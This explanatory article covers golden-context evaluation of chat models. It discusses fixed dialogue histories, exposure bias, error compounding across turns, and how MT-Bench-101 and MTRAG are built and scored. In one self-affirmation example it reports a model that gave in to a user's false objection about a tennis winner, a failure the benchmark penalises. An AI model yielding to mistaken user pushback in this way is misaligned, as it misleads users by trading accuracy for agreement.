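# Golden-context evaluation: testing conversational models on dialogue histories fixed in advance

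## What is a golden-context test?

Golden-context evaluation tests conversational AI models on dialogues prepared in advance. The tester gives the model an unfinished conversation in which someone has written both the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies, and has checked that the replies are correct. The model writes the next reply, and the tester scores it. Every model in the comparison gets the same conversation. If each model held the conversation itself instead, then by the fifth question its dialogue history would contain four of its own answers, good or bad.

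Much of the early work on language models used single prompts with no conversation before them. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, counts MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 two-turn dialogues, among the first curated benchmarks (standard test sets) to go further. The designer of a test with more than one turn has to decide what the model will see of the earlier turns. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the name "golden context" for a dialogue history fixed in advance to test chat models. *MT-Eval* (2024) calls the same thing "gold context" and contrasts it with "self-predicted context". Dialogue researchers were already using the phrase "golden context" in 2022, when *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* applied it to human-written utterances that open a conversation which the model then continues by talking to itself.

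### Why a tester can write the assistant's replies

A chat model keeps no memory of a conversation between one message and the next. When it refers to an earlier remark, it is reading that remark again as part of the latest request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API, the interface through which programs use its Claude models, as stateless by default, which means the programmer sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and has programmers reconstruct the earlier conversation as a list of alternating user and assistant messages.

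Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their servers. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread for five minutes after its last request, and OpenAI lets a new request refer to an earlier response. The programmer then has less to send, but the earlier messages remain part of the model's input, and OpenAI still bills for all of them at each turn. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) calculates how the computation grows with the conversation. If each exchange adds *L* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the input at turn *t* is *tL* tokens long. The attention computation, in which the model relates every token to every other, grows with the square of that length, so its total over *T* turns grows as *T*³*L*².

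The assistant's side of the conversation is just text in the request, so a tester can write it. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude. A golden-context test needs no other mechanism. It also works on Anthropic's newer models, which reject a "prefill", an assistant message put last in the list for the model to continue from mid-sentence. A golden-context history ends with a user message, so the model writes its whole reply from scratch.

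A reply written by a tester differs from a real one in one small way, which is that it has no reasoning behind it to send to the model. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and both companies have programmers send that reasoning back with the visible reply, in some cases encrypted. A model may therefore receive less from a written history than from its own, even where the words match exactly.

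### Turns, histories and 200 grams of flour

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. The *history* is everything the model receives before it writes the reply that the tester scores, including the user's latest message.

Suppose a user pastes in a recipe that needs 200 g of flour for four people at turn 1, and the model acknowledges it. At turn 2 the user asks how much flour the recipe needs for six people, and the right answer is 300 g. At turn 3 the user asks for half of that batch, which takes 150 g.

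Suppose a model doubles the recipe at turn 2 instead of multiplying it by one and a half, and answers 400 g. At turn 3 it correctly halves its earlier answer and gives 200 g. The answer key lists 150 g, so the tester marks the reply wrong, and the model loses two marks for one mistake. Anyone reading only the scores would conclude that the model can neither scale a recipe nor halve one.

The history in that test was *self-generated*, meaning that its assistant replies were the tested model's own from earlier in the conversation. A *fixed history* is written before the test and given unchanged to every model. If its assistant replies have been curated to make them correct, it is a *golden context*. On the golden version of the flour conversation, the model still says 400 g at turn 2 and still loses the mark. The tester then discards that reply and gives the model a history for turn 3 in which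 the assistant said 300 g. Turn 3 now tests only whether the model can halve that amount, and the tester marks its answer of 150 g correct.

This repair has two drawbacks. The golden history gives the model a number it could not work out for itself, and a user in a kitchen would have had no such help. It also hides whether the model would have recovered from its own mistake at turn 3. A model with its own 400 g in the history could still go back to the original recipe and answer 150 g, but the golden history has already corrected that figure to 300 g.

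A fixed history can contain bad assistant replies, in which case it is not golden. A tester could write an error, such as 400 g, into the assistant's turn-2 reply and give that history to every model, and the test would be as uniform as the golden one. Testers sometimes do this on purpose. One of the 13 tasks in MT-Bench-101 is self-correction, in which the assistant's first reply is wrong or imprecise, the user objects with good reason, and the model has to correct it. Bad fixed histories can also come from recordings. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes conversations that one model held with a simulated user, including some that the model went on to fail, and gives a different model the complete record up to the last user message. The second model then has to continue from whatever the first one said. When interpreting any fixed-history score, it helps to know who wrote the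 assistant's replies and whether anybody checked them.

### Five ways to run a multi-turn test

Golden context is one choice among several, and the alternatives differ in who writes which half of the conversation.

| Design | Who writes the user messages | Who writes the assistant messages in the history | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every-turn scoring on golden context | The test's makers, in advance | The test's makers, in advance; the tested model's replies never enter the history | A new reply at each turn |
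| Final-turn scoring | The test's makers, or a recorded user, in advance | The test's makers, or another model, in advance | Only the reply to the last user message |
| Replayed user turns | A real or simulated user in an earlier conversation, sent again unchanged | The tested model | The last reply or every reply |
| Simulated user | A language model that reacts to each reply | The tested model | The last reply, every reply or the outcome of the whole conversation |
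| Live people | A person who reacts to each reply | The tested model | Usually a person's rating of each reply or of the whole conversation |

In the first two designs, the dialogue history never includes the tested model's own replies. Every-turn scoring yields seven scored replies from a seven-turn conversation, while final-turn scoring yields one.

Replaying recorded user turns falls between a golden-context test and a live conversation. The model writes its own replies, which stay in the history for later turns, but the user's messages are fixed and do not change in response. If the model says 400 g at turn 2, a real cook might ask whether that is right, but the recorded cook asks for half the batch regardless. At worst, the model's replies depart so far from the original conversation that the prepared messages stop making sense, a problem known as conversation drift.

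Only simulated users and live people react to what the tested model says. Chen and colleagues compare eight existing benchmarks and find that the user or the surroundings respond to the tested model's actions in four of them, including their own. MT-Bench and MT-Bench-101 are among the four without such responses. A simulated user is a language model working from instructions. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), it receives information about the user it is to play, a description of that user's writing style and the conversation so far, and then writes the next message. Its appeal is its low cost, which in the same work was less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

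Conversation with live people is the standard of realism that all the other designs approximate, but it is a poor way to compare models. In *ComperDial*, Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024) point out that when people chat with several models, each conversation depends on the person having it, so no two models face the same conditions. They add that simulated users don't solve this problem, because the dialogue histories still differ. Their own data set gives every respondent the same context, taken from dialogues between humans. In total, 97 dialogue systems and two people responded to 15 dialogues of seven turns each, producing 10,395 replies to score.

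Test designers choose which replies to score separately from what the model reads. TurnFlow, for instance, runs a full conversation between the model and a simulated user, then scores only the model's last reply. Knowing that a benchmark "scores the final turn" is therefore not enough to tell whether the model wrote the earlier replies.

### An unanswered question on a competition forum

Test descriptions often leave out which history the model will read. The systems in ComperDial came from the Commonsense Persona-grounded Dialogue Challenge, a competition that ran on AIcrowd from November 2023 to March 2024. Each entry played one of two characters in seven-turn conversations, and the main ranking measured how many words its replies shared with human-written replies, the "gold references". According to the rules in AIcrowd's *Commonsense Dialogue Response Generation*, a model receives the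 first turn of a conversation and then, once it has responded, the further turns, which could describe two different tests.

In a forum thread headed *Historical dialogue*, one entrant asked whether the history at later turns would hold the gold references or the model's "actual previous responses". AIcrowd's later listing of the forum shows only one post in the thread, so it seems nobody answered there.

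The organisers' files show that the competition scored every turn on golden context. In AIcrowd's sample data, *dummy_data_task1_with_notes.json*, a woman called Anne is stuck in a queue and starts talking to a stranger, whose part the model plays. In the gold reference for the first turn, the stranger introduces himself as David and mentions a meeting. At the second turn, the history includes that reference as David's reply. Sony's script for testing entries locally works the same way. It reads the input for each turn from the data file, stores the model's replies for scoring and never feeds them back to the model.

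The entrant's own example shows why the answer mattered. In it, a hypothetical model replies to Anne with some sympathy about queues and says that it is also in a rush, but gives no name and mentions no meeting. In her next prepared line, Anne greets David by name and worries about his meeting. That line follows naturally from the gold reference, but after the model's reply, Anne would know things that nobody had told her. A model built to handle such inconsistencies would have been prepared for a problem that the competition did not pose.

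### Notation

To state the difference between the two kinds of history exactly, let *h* be a history, π a model, and π(*h*) the reply the model writes after reading *h*. The reply's score is *s*(π(*h*), *h*), which includes *h* because the grader may need the history to judge the reply. At turn 3 of the flour conversation, for example, 200 g earns no marks under a strict answer key, but a grader who looked only at the last step would accept it after a history that says 400 g.

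A test result is an average of such scores, and what matters is which histories go into it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, draw the line in work on training dialogue models. They separate histories taken from a fixed log from histories that arise when the model itself takes part in the conversation. The same split serves for testing. Write *D* for a curated collection of histories and *d*<sup>π</sup> for the spread of histories that model π produces in conversation. The two averages are

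$$S_{\text{gold}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\,[\,s(\pi(h), h)\,]$$

$$S_{\text{self}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d^{\pi}}\,[\,s(\pi(h), h)\,]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over histories drawn from the source named beneath it. With every-turn scoring, a dialogue of *T* turns contributes *T* histories to *D*, one ending at each user message. With final-turn scoring it contributes one.

In the first formula, the model affects only the reply, so *D* stays the same when π is replaced by another model. In the second, the model also affects the histories, so a difference between two models' scores may come from how they answered, what they had to answer, or both. The distribution *d*<sup>π</sup> also depends on the user: the same model will encounter different histories with a simulated user than with real people. Researchers who borrow terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is a rule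 for choosing actions, call the first kind of test off-policy and the second on-policy. *AMemGym* (2026) uses these terms and objects to off-policy tests of a model's memory because their data do not reflect the consequences of the model's own actions.

In the flour conversation, the model scores one point for each correct amount at turns 2 and 3. On golden context it gets turn 2 wrong and turn 3 right, so *S*<sub>gold</sub> is 1/2. On its own history it gets both wrong, so *S*<sub>self</sub> is 0.

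## Why do errors build up across turns?

The model in the flour conversation lost its second mark because it used its own earlier mistake in the next calculation. Long before chat models, researchers found the same problem in systems that write a single sentence, where the mistakes are individual words instead of whole replies.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In training, developers normally break that loop. They have the model predict the next word of a real sentence, then give it the correct word, whatever it predicted, before it predicts the one after. This procedure is called *teacher forcing*, which Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, credit to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Every-turn scoring on golden context does the same thing with whole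 replies. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that take in video and sound, uses the name "teacher forcing" for its golden-context condition.

During training, the model sees only correct text, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own. In use, it has to continue from whatever it has written, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, and the usual source for the name is *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues.

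*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) explains that one wrong word may put the model in a situation it never met in training, where it is more likely to choose another wrong word. The paper proposes a remedy called *scheduled sampling*, which randomly chooses, before each word in training, whether the model reads the true previous word or its own guess. The true word is more likely to be chosen at first, and the guess becomes more likely as the model improves.

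Scheduled sampling raised a photo-captioning model's score on BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. The score fell to 11.2 when the model read its own guesses from the start of training, because an untrained model's guesses are close to random and it learns little from them. Bengio and colleagues also tried mixing in random words instead of the model's guesses, which gave a score of 29.2. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on the model's own mistakes rather than from noise in general.

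Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in methods of this kind. Suppose the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the correct sentence is "walk", so the training pushes the model to write "walk" again. The answer key in the flour conversation had the same flaw.

### A question about a dog

In conversational question answering, a system reads a passage and answers a chain of questions about it. The official evaluation for CoQA, a data set of this kind, let systems read the human-written answers to all earlier questions, which makes it a golden-context test. By November 2019, the top system on its leaderboard had outscored people. In *Do not let the history haunt you*, Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) replaced those human answers with the ones given by the system they were testing, SDNet. Its F1 score, which measures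 word overlap with the reference answers, fell from 76.0 to 71.6. The score dropped for all five kinds of passage, from children's stories to Wikipedia.

One example comes from a story about a girl and her dog who meet a bear in the woods. The fifth question asks how the dog felt, and SDNet wrongly answers "little". The sixth asks again how he felt. With the human answers in its history, SDNet correctly answers that the dog "was acting very interested". With its own earlier answers there instead, it answers "was thinking of turning back", which is what the girl felt.

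The golden history gave SDNet the answer to the sixth question, because the human answer to the fifth was "acting very interested". Mandya and colleagues present this example as one wrong answer causing the next, but the gap of 4.4 points combines the harm from a system's own mistakes with the help from somebody else's correct answers.

SDNet read only the last two answers, so a mistake could affect answers beyond the next two only by causing another mistake. That may be why the gap between its scores with human answers in the history and with its own grew only modestly with length. On the children's stories, the gap was 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 questions and 6.8 points in longer ones. Retraining with a version of scheduled sampling closed about two thirds of the gap on these stories. It raised F1 with the system's own answers in the history from 54.1 to 59.1, compared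 with 61.6 for the original system with human answers.

### Ten turns of self-talk

*Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation*, a 2022 study by Leyang Cui and colleagues, examined the question in open conversation. They trained BART, a small language model by today's standards, on golden context from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of over 18,000 conversations in which two people chat about a topic. They then gave the model one opening message and had it play both speakers for ten turns, counting each message as a turn. They used a second model, trained to detect contradictions in dialogue, to check whether each message was coherent with those before it.

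For comparison, BART also generated each message from the golden context up to that point. Cui and colleagues call the result the "ceiling performance", because no chatbot in real use has a golden context. They also trained another version of BART that receives only the previous message.

| What the model reads | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden context | 99.7% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
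| The whole conversation with itself | 99.2% | 96.5% | 79.2% | 48.7% | 21.9% |
| Only the last message of that conversation | 99.2% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 57.2% | 34.9% |

Coherence hardly fell with golden context, but when BART responded to a history containing its own earlier messages, only about one in five of its messages was coherent by the end of the conversation. Starting with more golden messages only delayed the decline.

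Self-talk doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem here, although it lacks the sensible messages a person would contribute to half of a real conversation. When annotators chatted with BART and rated its coherence from 0 to 2, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.74 in self-talk. A history that already contradicts itself may allow no fully consistent reply, so some of the decline in the percentages comes from harder histories rather than worse writing.

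BART could still write good replies late in a conversation. Cui and colleagues had it write 20 candidates for each message and used the contradiction detector to choose among them, which raised coherence at turn 10 from 21.9% to 86.4%. The second figure is inflated because they used the same detector to grade the messages.

The bottom row of the table matters most for anyone who compares models. On golden context, the version that reads the whole conversation looked better, with a perplexity of 17.8 against 21.3 for the version that reads one message. Perplexity falls as a model gives more probability to the reply a person actually wrote, so lower is better. In self-talk, the whole-conversation version stayed ahead on coherence for four turns and then fell behind. Because perplexity and coherence are different measures, these results don't show the ranking reversing on a single test, but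 simple arithmetic shows how that can happen.

### Two models that change places

Suppose model A gives a wrong reply 4% of the time when its history contains no errors, and 50% of the time once it contains at least one. For model B, these rates are 6% and 8%. Suppose also that errors stay in the history and that further errors don't raise these rates.

Golden context keeps the history clean at every turn, so A scores 96% and B scores 94%, however long the conversation is. A wins.

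On self-generated histories, a model reaches turn *t* with a clean history only if it got all *t* − 1 earlier replies right. Its chance of error at that turn is the clean rate times the chance of a clean history, plus the higher rate times the chance of a spoiled one. For A at turn 10, the chance of a clean history is 0.96⁹, or 69.3%, which gives

$$0.693 \times 0.04 + 0.307 \times 0.50 \approx 0.181$$

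For B the chance of a clean history is 0.94⁹, or 57.3%, and

$$0.573 \times 0.06 + 0.427 \times 0.08 \approx 0.069$$

| Turn | A: clean history | A: wrong reply | B: clean history | B: wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 5.8% | 94.0% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 7.6% | 88.4% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 84.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 18.1% | 57.3% | 6.9% |

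From turn 3 onward, B is less likely than A to make a mistake. Over all ten turns, A averages 1.15 mistakes and B averages 0.65, compared with the 0.4 and 0.6 that their golden-context error rates would predict. B is more likely than A to have an earlier mistake in its history by turn 10, but it is much less likely to make another mistake when it does.

The golden-context test measured the 4% and the 6% accurately, but it didn't measure the 50% or the 8% because it never gave either model a history containing an error.

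### The T²ε bound

The standard answer to how much worse a model can do than its golden-context score comes from *imitation learning*, the study of programs that learn a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learned to play a racing game and Mario Bros. A good driver rarely goes near the edge of the track, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back from it. A program that drifts a little reaches situations where it has no example to copy, and so drifts further.

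Let ε be the learner's average chance of departing from the expert's choice on the expert's own histories. Let *J* be the total cost of a run of *T* turns, with each turn costing between 0 and 1, and let π\* be the expert. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

Until the learner first departs from the expert, its history is one the expert could have produced, so the error rates behind ε still apply. The probability that it departs within *T* turns is at most the sum of the probabilities for each turn, which is *T*ε. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining turn, for a total of at most *T*. Multiplying this total by the probability of departing gives an upper bound of *T*²ε.

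With an ε of 4% and ten turns, the learner may lose up to 4 marks more than the expert, while multiplying its error rate on the expert's histories by the number of turns gives only 0.4. If the risk is the same at every turn, the limit falls to ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, or 2.2 marks, because a late error affects fewer turns. The loss can reach the full *T*²ε only if all the risk falls on the first turn.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem and note that growth with the square of *T* really occurs. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

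$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

This formula applies to a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which each depends on the last, so one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip cancels the first. With an ε of 1%, a chain of ten steps has 0.52 wrong outputs on average, and a chain of twenty has 1.86, about 3.6 times as many. If every step had correct inputs, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

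The same work gives a smaller bound when mistakes are easy to repair. Suppose an expert who took over after any mistake could finish the run at an extra cost of at most *u*. The learner's total cost is then at most *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε′, where ε′ is its error rate on histories that it produced itself. If the expert could get back on course within a few turns, *u* is small and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But a golden-context test can't measure ε′. For model A, ε′ is 11.5% over ten turns, compared with 4% on golden contexts.

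Ross and colleagues proposed the DAgger algorithm to reduce ε′. The learner acts, the expert labels what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies the idea to a search system that looks for evidence in several steps, where a wrong passage stays in the query for every later step.

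### Where dialogue differs

Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is mathematically a form of this expert imitation, so the theorem also applies to text generated word by word. The theorem fits conversation less closely.

The guarantee is weaker for a conversational test because the theorem's ε counts every departure from the expert, whereas the test counts only bad replies, and a message can have many good replies. A model that answers "300 g, or about two and a half cups" at turn 2 passes that turn. From then on, though, its history differs from the one the test's makers wrote, so the first step of the proof no longer holds. A model could be perfect on golden context and still go wrong on histories made up entirely of its own good replies.

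Conversation differs from driving in other ways that make errors build up less than in the worst case. Many questions don't depend on earlier answers, so a mistake about flour does no harm when the user moves on to oven temperatures. The user's own messages also stay in the history, so a model can go back to the recipe and start again. The user may also object to a wrong reply, whereas nothing tells a driver that the road ahead has changed because of a mistake.

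Wang and colleagues extend the quadratic bound to dialogue, giving early departures the most weight. In a ten-turn conversation, a departure at the first turn counts ten times as much as one at the last. Their example is a maths tutor that makes a small mistake, and the student then points it out or gets confused. They consider this dangerous because a tutor trained only on flawless conversations has never practised dealing with a complaint. A tutor that can take correction, however, could use the same complaint to recover.

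### Can models recover?

Model A's 18.1% depends on the assumption that an error keeps doing harm for the rest of the conversation. If a single correct reply were enough to undo the effect, A's error rate *p* would settle where *p* = 0.50*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*), which is 7.4%. B's would settle at 6.1%, so B would still be ahead, but only narrowly.

The main evidence for recovery comes from *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2019). They trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue passages from real articles and passages it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better. The scores for quality and variety differed by about 1% or less, and the difference did not grow as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters found gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 in quality on a five-point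 scale, and slightly over 0.1 in how well the continuation fitted what came before.

When He and colleagues then shuffled the words of the real passages, the damage was greater, between 6% and 10% on BLEU, but it faded as the model kept writing. They call this a "self-recovery ability" and suggest that it may counteract exposure bias.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it write completions of up to 512 tokens and compared its choices with those of a second GPT-2, tuned on Wikipedia text, that stood in for an ideal writer. When the model always chose the likeliest next word, it accumulated 61% more error than it would have without compounding. When it chose words more randomly, the excess was 25%. Total error grew faster than linearly with length, as the theory predicts, but stayed far below the worst case. A 61% excess is about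 1.6 times the error without compounding, while the worst case over 512 tokens, *T*²ε, would be 512 times that error.

They also found that perplexity, which developers measure on correct text, correlated almost perfectly with the error per word (0.9997) but poorly with the accumulated error (0.40). As in the example of models A and B, a measure taken on clean histories captures the rate of first mistakes but not what follows from them.

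The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. He and colleagues studied much shorter passages and mostly chose words at random in proportion to their probability. Arora and colleagues also found less compounding (39%) with that method. Both experiments used free text, in which a model can drift off topic and still write a respectable paragraph. An invented date in a biography barely affects measures of style, but 400 g of flour is an error if the recipe needs a different amount.

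Whether current conversational models recover from errors seems to depend on the task and the instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on a 36-turn exchange. With light prompts, reading their own earlier transmissions instead of the real ones made no clear difference. With an over-detailed prompt, models that read their own transmissions drifted steadily further from the real ones within ten turns and did not recover. In *IMUG-Bench* (2026), scores for generated images fell as conversations went on, but scores for text answers showed no steady trend. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces at least 70% of errors in its multi-turn tests to the model's earlier replies.

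Developers can also train models to recover from errors. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on fixed histories and another on its own conversations with a simulated user. The second copy did better at maths tutoring, with 89.3% accuracy against 85.0%, but worse at editing documents, with a BLEU score of 26.1 against 33.8. Training on self-generated histories gave better results on both tasks, at 91.5% and 34.6, only after they had also trained the simulated user on recorded conversations to make it less likely to accept bad work.

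## How is a golden-context test built and scored?

A golden-context test needs finished conversations whose assistant replies are good enough to replace the tested model's own. MT-Bench-101, published in February 2024, contains 1,388 such conversations, and Bai and colleagues describe each step of making and scoring them.

### From 13,000 drafts to 1,388 dialogues

Bai and colleagues drew up 13 tasks based on logs of real chatbot conversations and ideas from educational psychology. For each task, they wrote a prompt with rules and sample dialogues. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then wrote both speakers' lines in over 1,000 draft dialogues. For general reasoning, the prompt supplied a puzzle and its solution, so GPT-4 only had to spread the reasoning over several turns.

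Five annotators then screened every draft and kept a dialogue only if all five considered it high quality. They removed dialogues that broke the task's rules, repeated another dialogue with a few words changed, contained common-sense errors or depended on events after 2022. They rejected about nine in ten drafts, which left 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns.

A unanimous vote is good at catching slips that any careful reader could spot. If each annotator independently overlooks such a slip three times in ten, all five overlook it about once in 400. The vote does little against errors that all five would make themselves, which is a risk when the dialogues cover 30 topics, including medicine, law and astronomy. Bai and colleagues accept that some of GPT-4's mistakes may remain.

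| Task | What the model has to do | Dialogues | Scored replies per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context memory | Use details from earlier in the conversation | 80 | 3.0 |
| Anaphora resolution | Work out what words such as "it" refer to | 153 | 2.7 |
| Separate input | Take instructions from one message and material from later ones | 149 | 4.2 |
| Topic shift | Follow a sudden change of subject | 83 | 3.0 |
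| Content confusion | Tell apart questions that look alike but differ in meaning | 147 | 2.4 |
| Content rephrasing | Reword the last reply for a new purpose | 136 | 1.9 |
| Format rephrasing | Put the last reply into another format | 74 | 1.7 |
| Self-correction | Correct a wrong reply after a fair objection | 77 | 1.0 |
| Self-affirmation | Stand by a correct reply after a mistaken objection | 73 | 1.0 |
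| Mathematical reasoning | Solve a maths problem over several turns | 108 | 2.1 |
| General reasoning | Solve a puzzle over several turns | 71 | 3.1 |
| Instruction clarification | Ask about an unclear request | 150 | 2.8 |
| Proactive interaction | Keep the conversation going with questions or comments | 87 | 4.1 |

In six tasks (context memory, anaphora resolution, self-correction, self-affirmation and the two kinds of rephrasing), the first turn only sets up the problem. For these tasks, the tester takes the assistant's first reply from the curated dialogue and starts scoring at turn 2, which leaves 3,615 scored replies across the whole test.

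### The procedure

Call the user's messages in a dialogue *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>T</sub> and the curated replies *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>T</sub>. For each dialogue, the tester does the following:

1. At turn *t*, assemble the history *h*<sub>t</sub> from *u*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *u*<sub>t</sub>, in the tested model's own chat format.
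2. Have the model write one reply, *r*<sub>t</sub> = π(*h*<sub>t</sub>).
3. Give the judge *h*<sub>t</sub> and *r*<sub>t</sub>, and record the score.
4. Discard *r*<sub>t</sub>, add *g*<sub>t</sub> to the history and move on to the next turn.
5. After the last turn, give the dialogue the lowest score recorded.

Because the model's replies don't affect later histories, the tester can send all the turns at once or in any order. The last curated reply, *g*<sub>T</sub>, is not part of any history.

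The chat format in step 1 marks who wrote each message. *核心概念*, a guide to the basic concepts of Alibaba's Qwen models, shows one example, where each message opens with a special marker and the speaker's role and closes with another marker. If a tester pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, the model would receive it as a transcript instead of a conversation to continue.

One dialogue from the separate-input task begins with a user who asks for a synonym of "the following word" but doesn't give the word. The right response is to ask for it. One model supplied its own word, "happy", and offered "joyful" as the synonym. The judge gave this response 1 out of 10.

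Bai and colleagues say they use golden context to keep conversations from drifting, which makes the dialogues smoother and more rational, and to make the evaluation fair, since every model responds to the same history. Drift is a particular risk in tasks such as instruction clarification, where the user's second message answers a question the assistant has just asked.

### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 also graded the replies. Its instructions describe the earlier conversation as "ground truth history" that needs no grading and include criteria written for the task. The judge must explain its view before giving a score from 1 to 10.

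The criteria can be strict. In one self-affirmation dialogue, the assistant correctly names Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open, and the user objects that Dominic Thiem won. One model apologised, told the user "You are correct", and then repeated that Djokovic had won. GPT-4 gave this reply 1 out of 10 because the model had first given in to a false objection, even though the reply named the right winner.

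GPT-4 wrote the histories, judged the replies and also took the test, where it came first with an average of 8.86. To check for favouritism, Bai and colleagues had Qwen-72B-Chat regrade the top five models. The order stayed the same, but GPT-4's lead over the runner-up, Yi-34B-Chat, shrank from 0.76 points to 0.15. The two judges differed most over maths, where GPT-4 gave Yi-34B-Chat 4.07 and Qwen gave it 7.77. A judge that overlooks mathematical errors or prefers its own way of setting out a solution could produce this pattern.

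All 21 models in the test date from early 2024 or before, so their scores are outdated. The questions about how to combine and check scores still apply to newer tests.

### The lowest score counts

Suppose two models, C and D, receive these scores on a four-turn dialogue:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Model D | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6 |

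C has the higher mean score, but D scores higher under MT-Bench-101's rule. If the dialogue is about scaling a recipe, a cook who follows C's third answer will ruin the dish even if the other three answers are good.

Bai and colleagues justify the rule similarly, arguing that one failed reply can spoil the whole dialogue when turns depend closely on each other. Golden context removes consequences that a mistake would otherwise have, and the minimum rule restores some of them. It does so crudely, applying the same penalty whether the mistake comes first or last and whether or not anything later depends on it.

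The minimum rule was also meant to stop models from raising their scores by copying patterns in the curated replies, which seemed to be happening in some tasks where scores rose from turn to turn. Under this rule, a poor first reply still counts in full.

Scoring a dialogue by its lowest-scoring reply tends to give longer dialogues lower scores. Suppose each of a model's replies independently has a 90% chance of scoring 9 and a 10% chance of scoring 3. Its mean score is 8.4 however long the dialogue is, but its expected lowest score over *T* scored replies is 3 + 6 × 0.9<sup>*T*</sup>, which is 8.4 for one reply, 7.9 for two and 6.9 for four. Two models can still be compared fairly on the same dialogues, but the rule distorts comparisons between tasks with different numbers of scored replies. The 21 models averaged 7.98 on self-correction, which has one scored reply per dialogue, and 6.37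 on separate input, which has about four. Some of that gap may come from the scoring rule rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

To check the method against human opinion, Bai and colleagues had five experts rate 100 whole dialogues from 1 to 10, with a majority vote to settle each rating. They measured how often two raters agreed on a dialogue:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 80% |
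| GPT-4 with the experts, full method | 87% |
| GPT-4 with the experts, without scoring guidelines | 77% |
| GPT-4 with the experts, mean instead of lowest score | 75% |

The 87% figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges better than a person. With 100 dialogues, the margin of error is about seven points either way, as large as GPT-4's lead over the experts. A majority vote is also steadier than any single expert, so it may be easier to agree with. The 12-point fall without the minimum rule is stronger evidence, suggesting that people also mark down a whole conversation for one bad reply.

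### MTRAG: repairing each reply before the next question

GPT-4 wrote whole dialogues for MT-Bench-101, and people discarded the bad ones. For *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), people corrected each reply during the conversation. This benchmark tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and answers from the passages it finds.

Thirteen trained annotators chatted with a working system of this kind. After each question, they replaced unhelpful passages and edited the answer drafted by the model Mixtral 8×7B before asking the next question, so each later question follows from a corrected answer. They edited 92% of the answers to make them faithful to the passages, relevant, natural and complete. In a second stage, annotators reviewed 126 conversations. They could reject a conversation or repair its answers, but not change its questions,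 because that might have broken the flow. The final set has 110 conversations.

Katsis and colleagues use every-turn scoring. They define a task as a question plus the corrected conversation before it, and the 110 conversations yield 842 tasks.

MTRAG has no minimum rule and counts each task equally, so the longest conversation (12 turns) has four times the weight of the shortest (three turns). Tasks from the same conversation share most of their text, so the 842 tasks are less varied than 842 unrelated tasks would be.

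Each curated answer serves as the answer key at its own turn and as part of the history at later turns. For grading, Katsis and colleagues adapted a method from *RAD-Bench* (Kuo, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which an LLM judge compares every reply in a three-turn dialogue with a reference answer. MTRAG uses several judges and takes the median of their scores. When the documents don't contain the answer to a question, a model instead gets full marks for saying that it doesn't know and zero for answering anyway.

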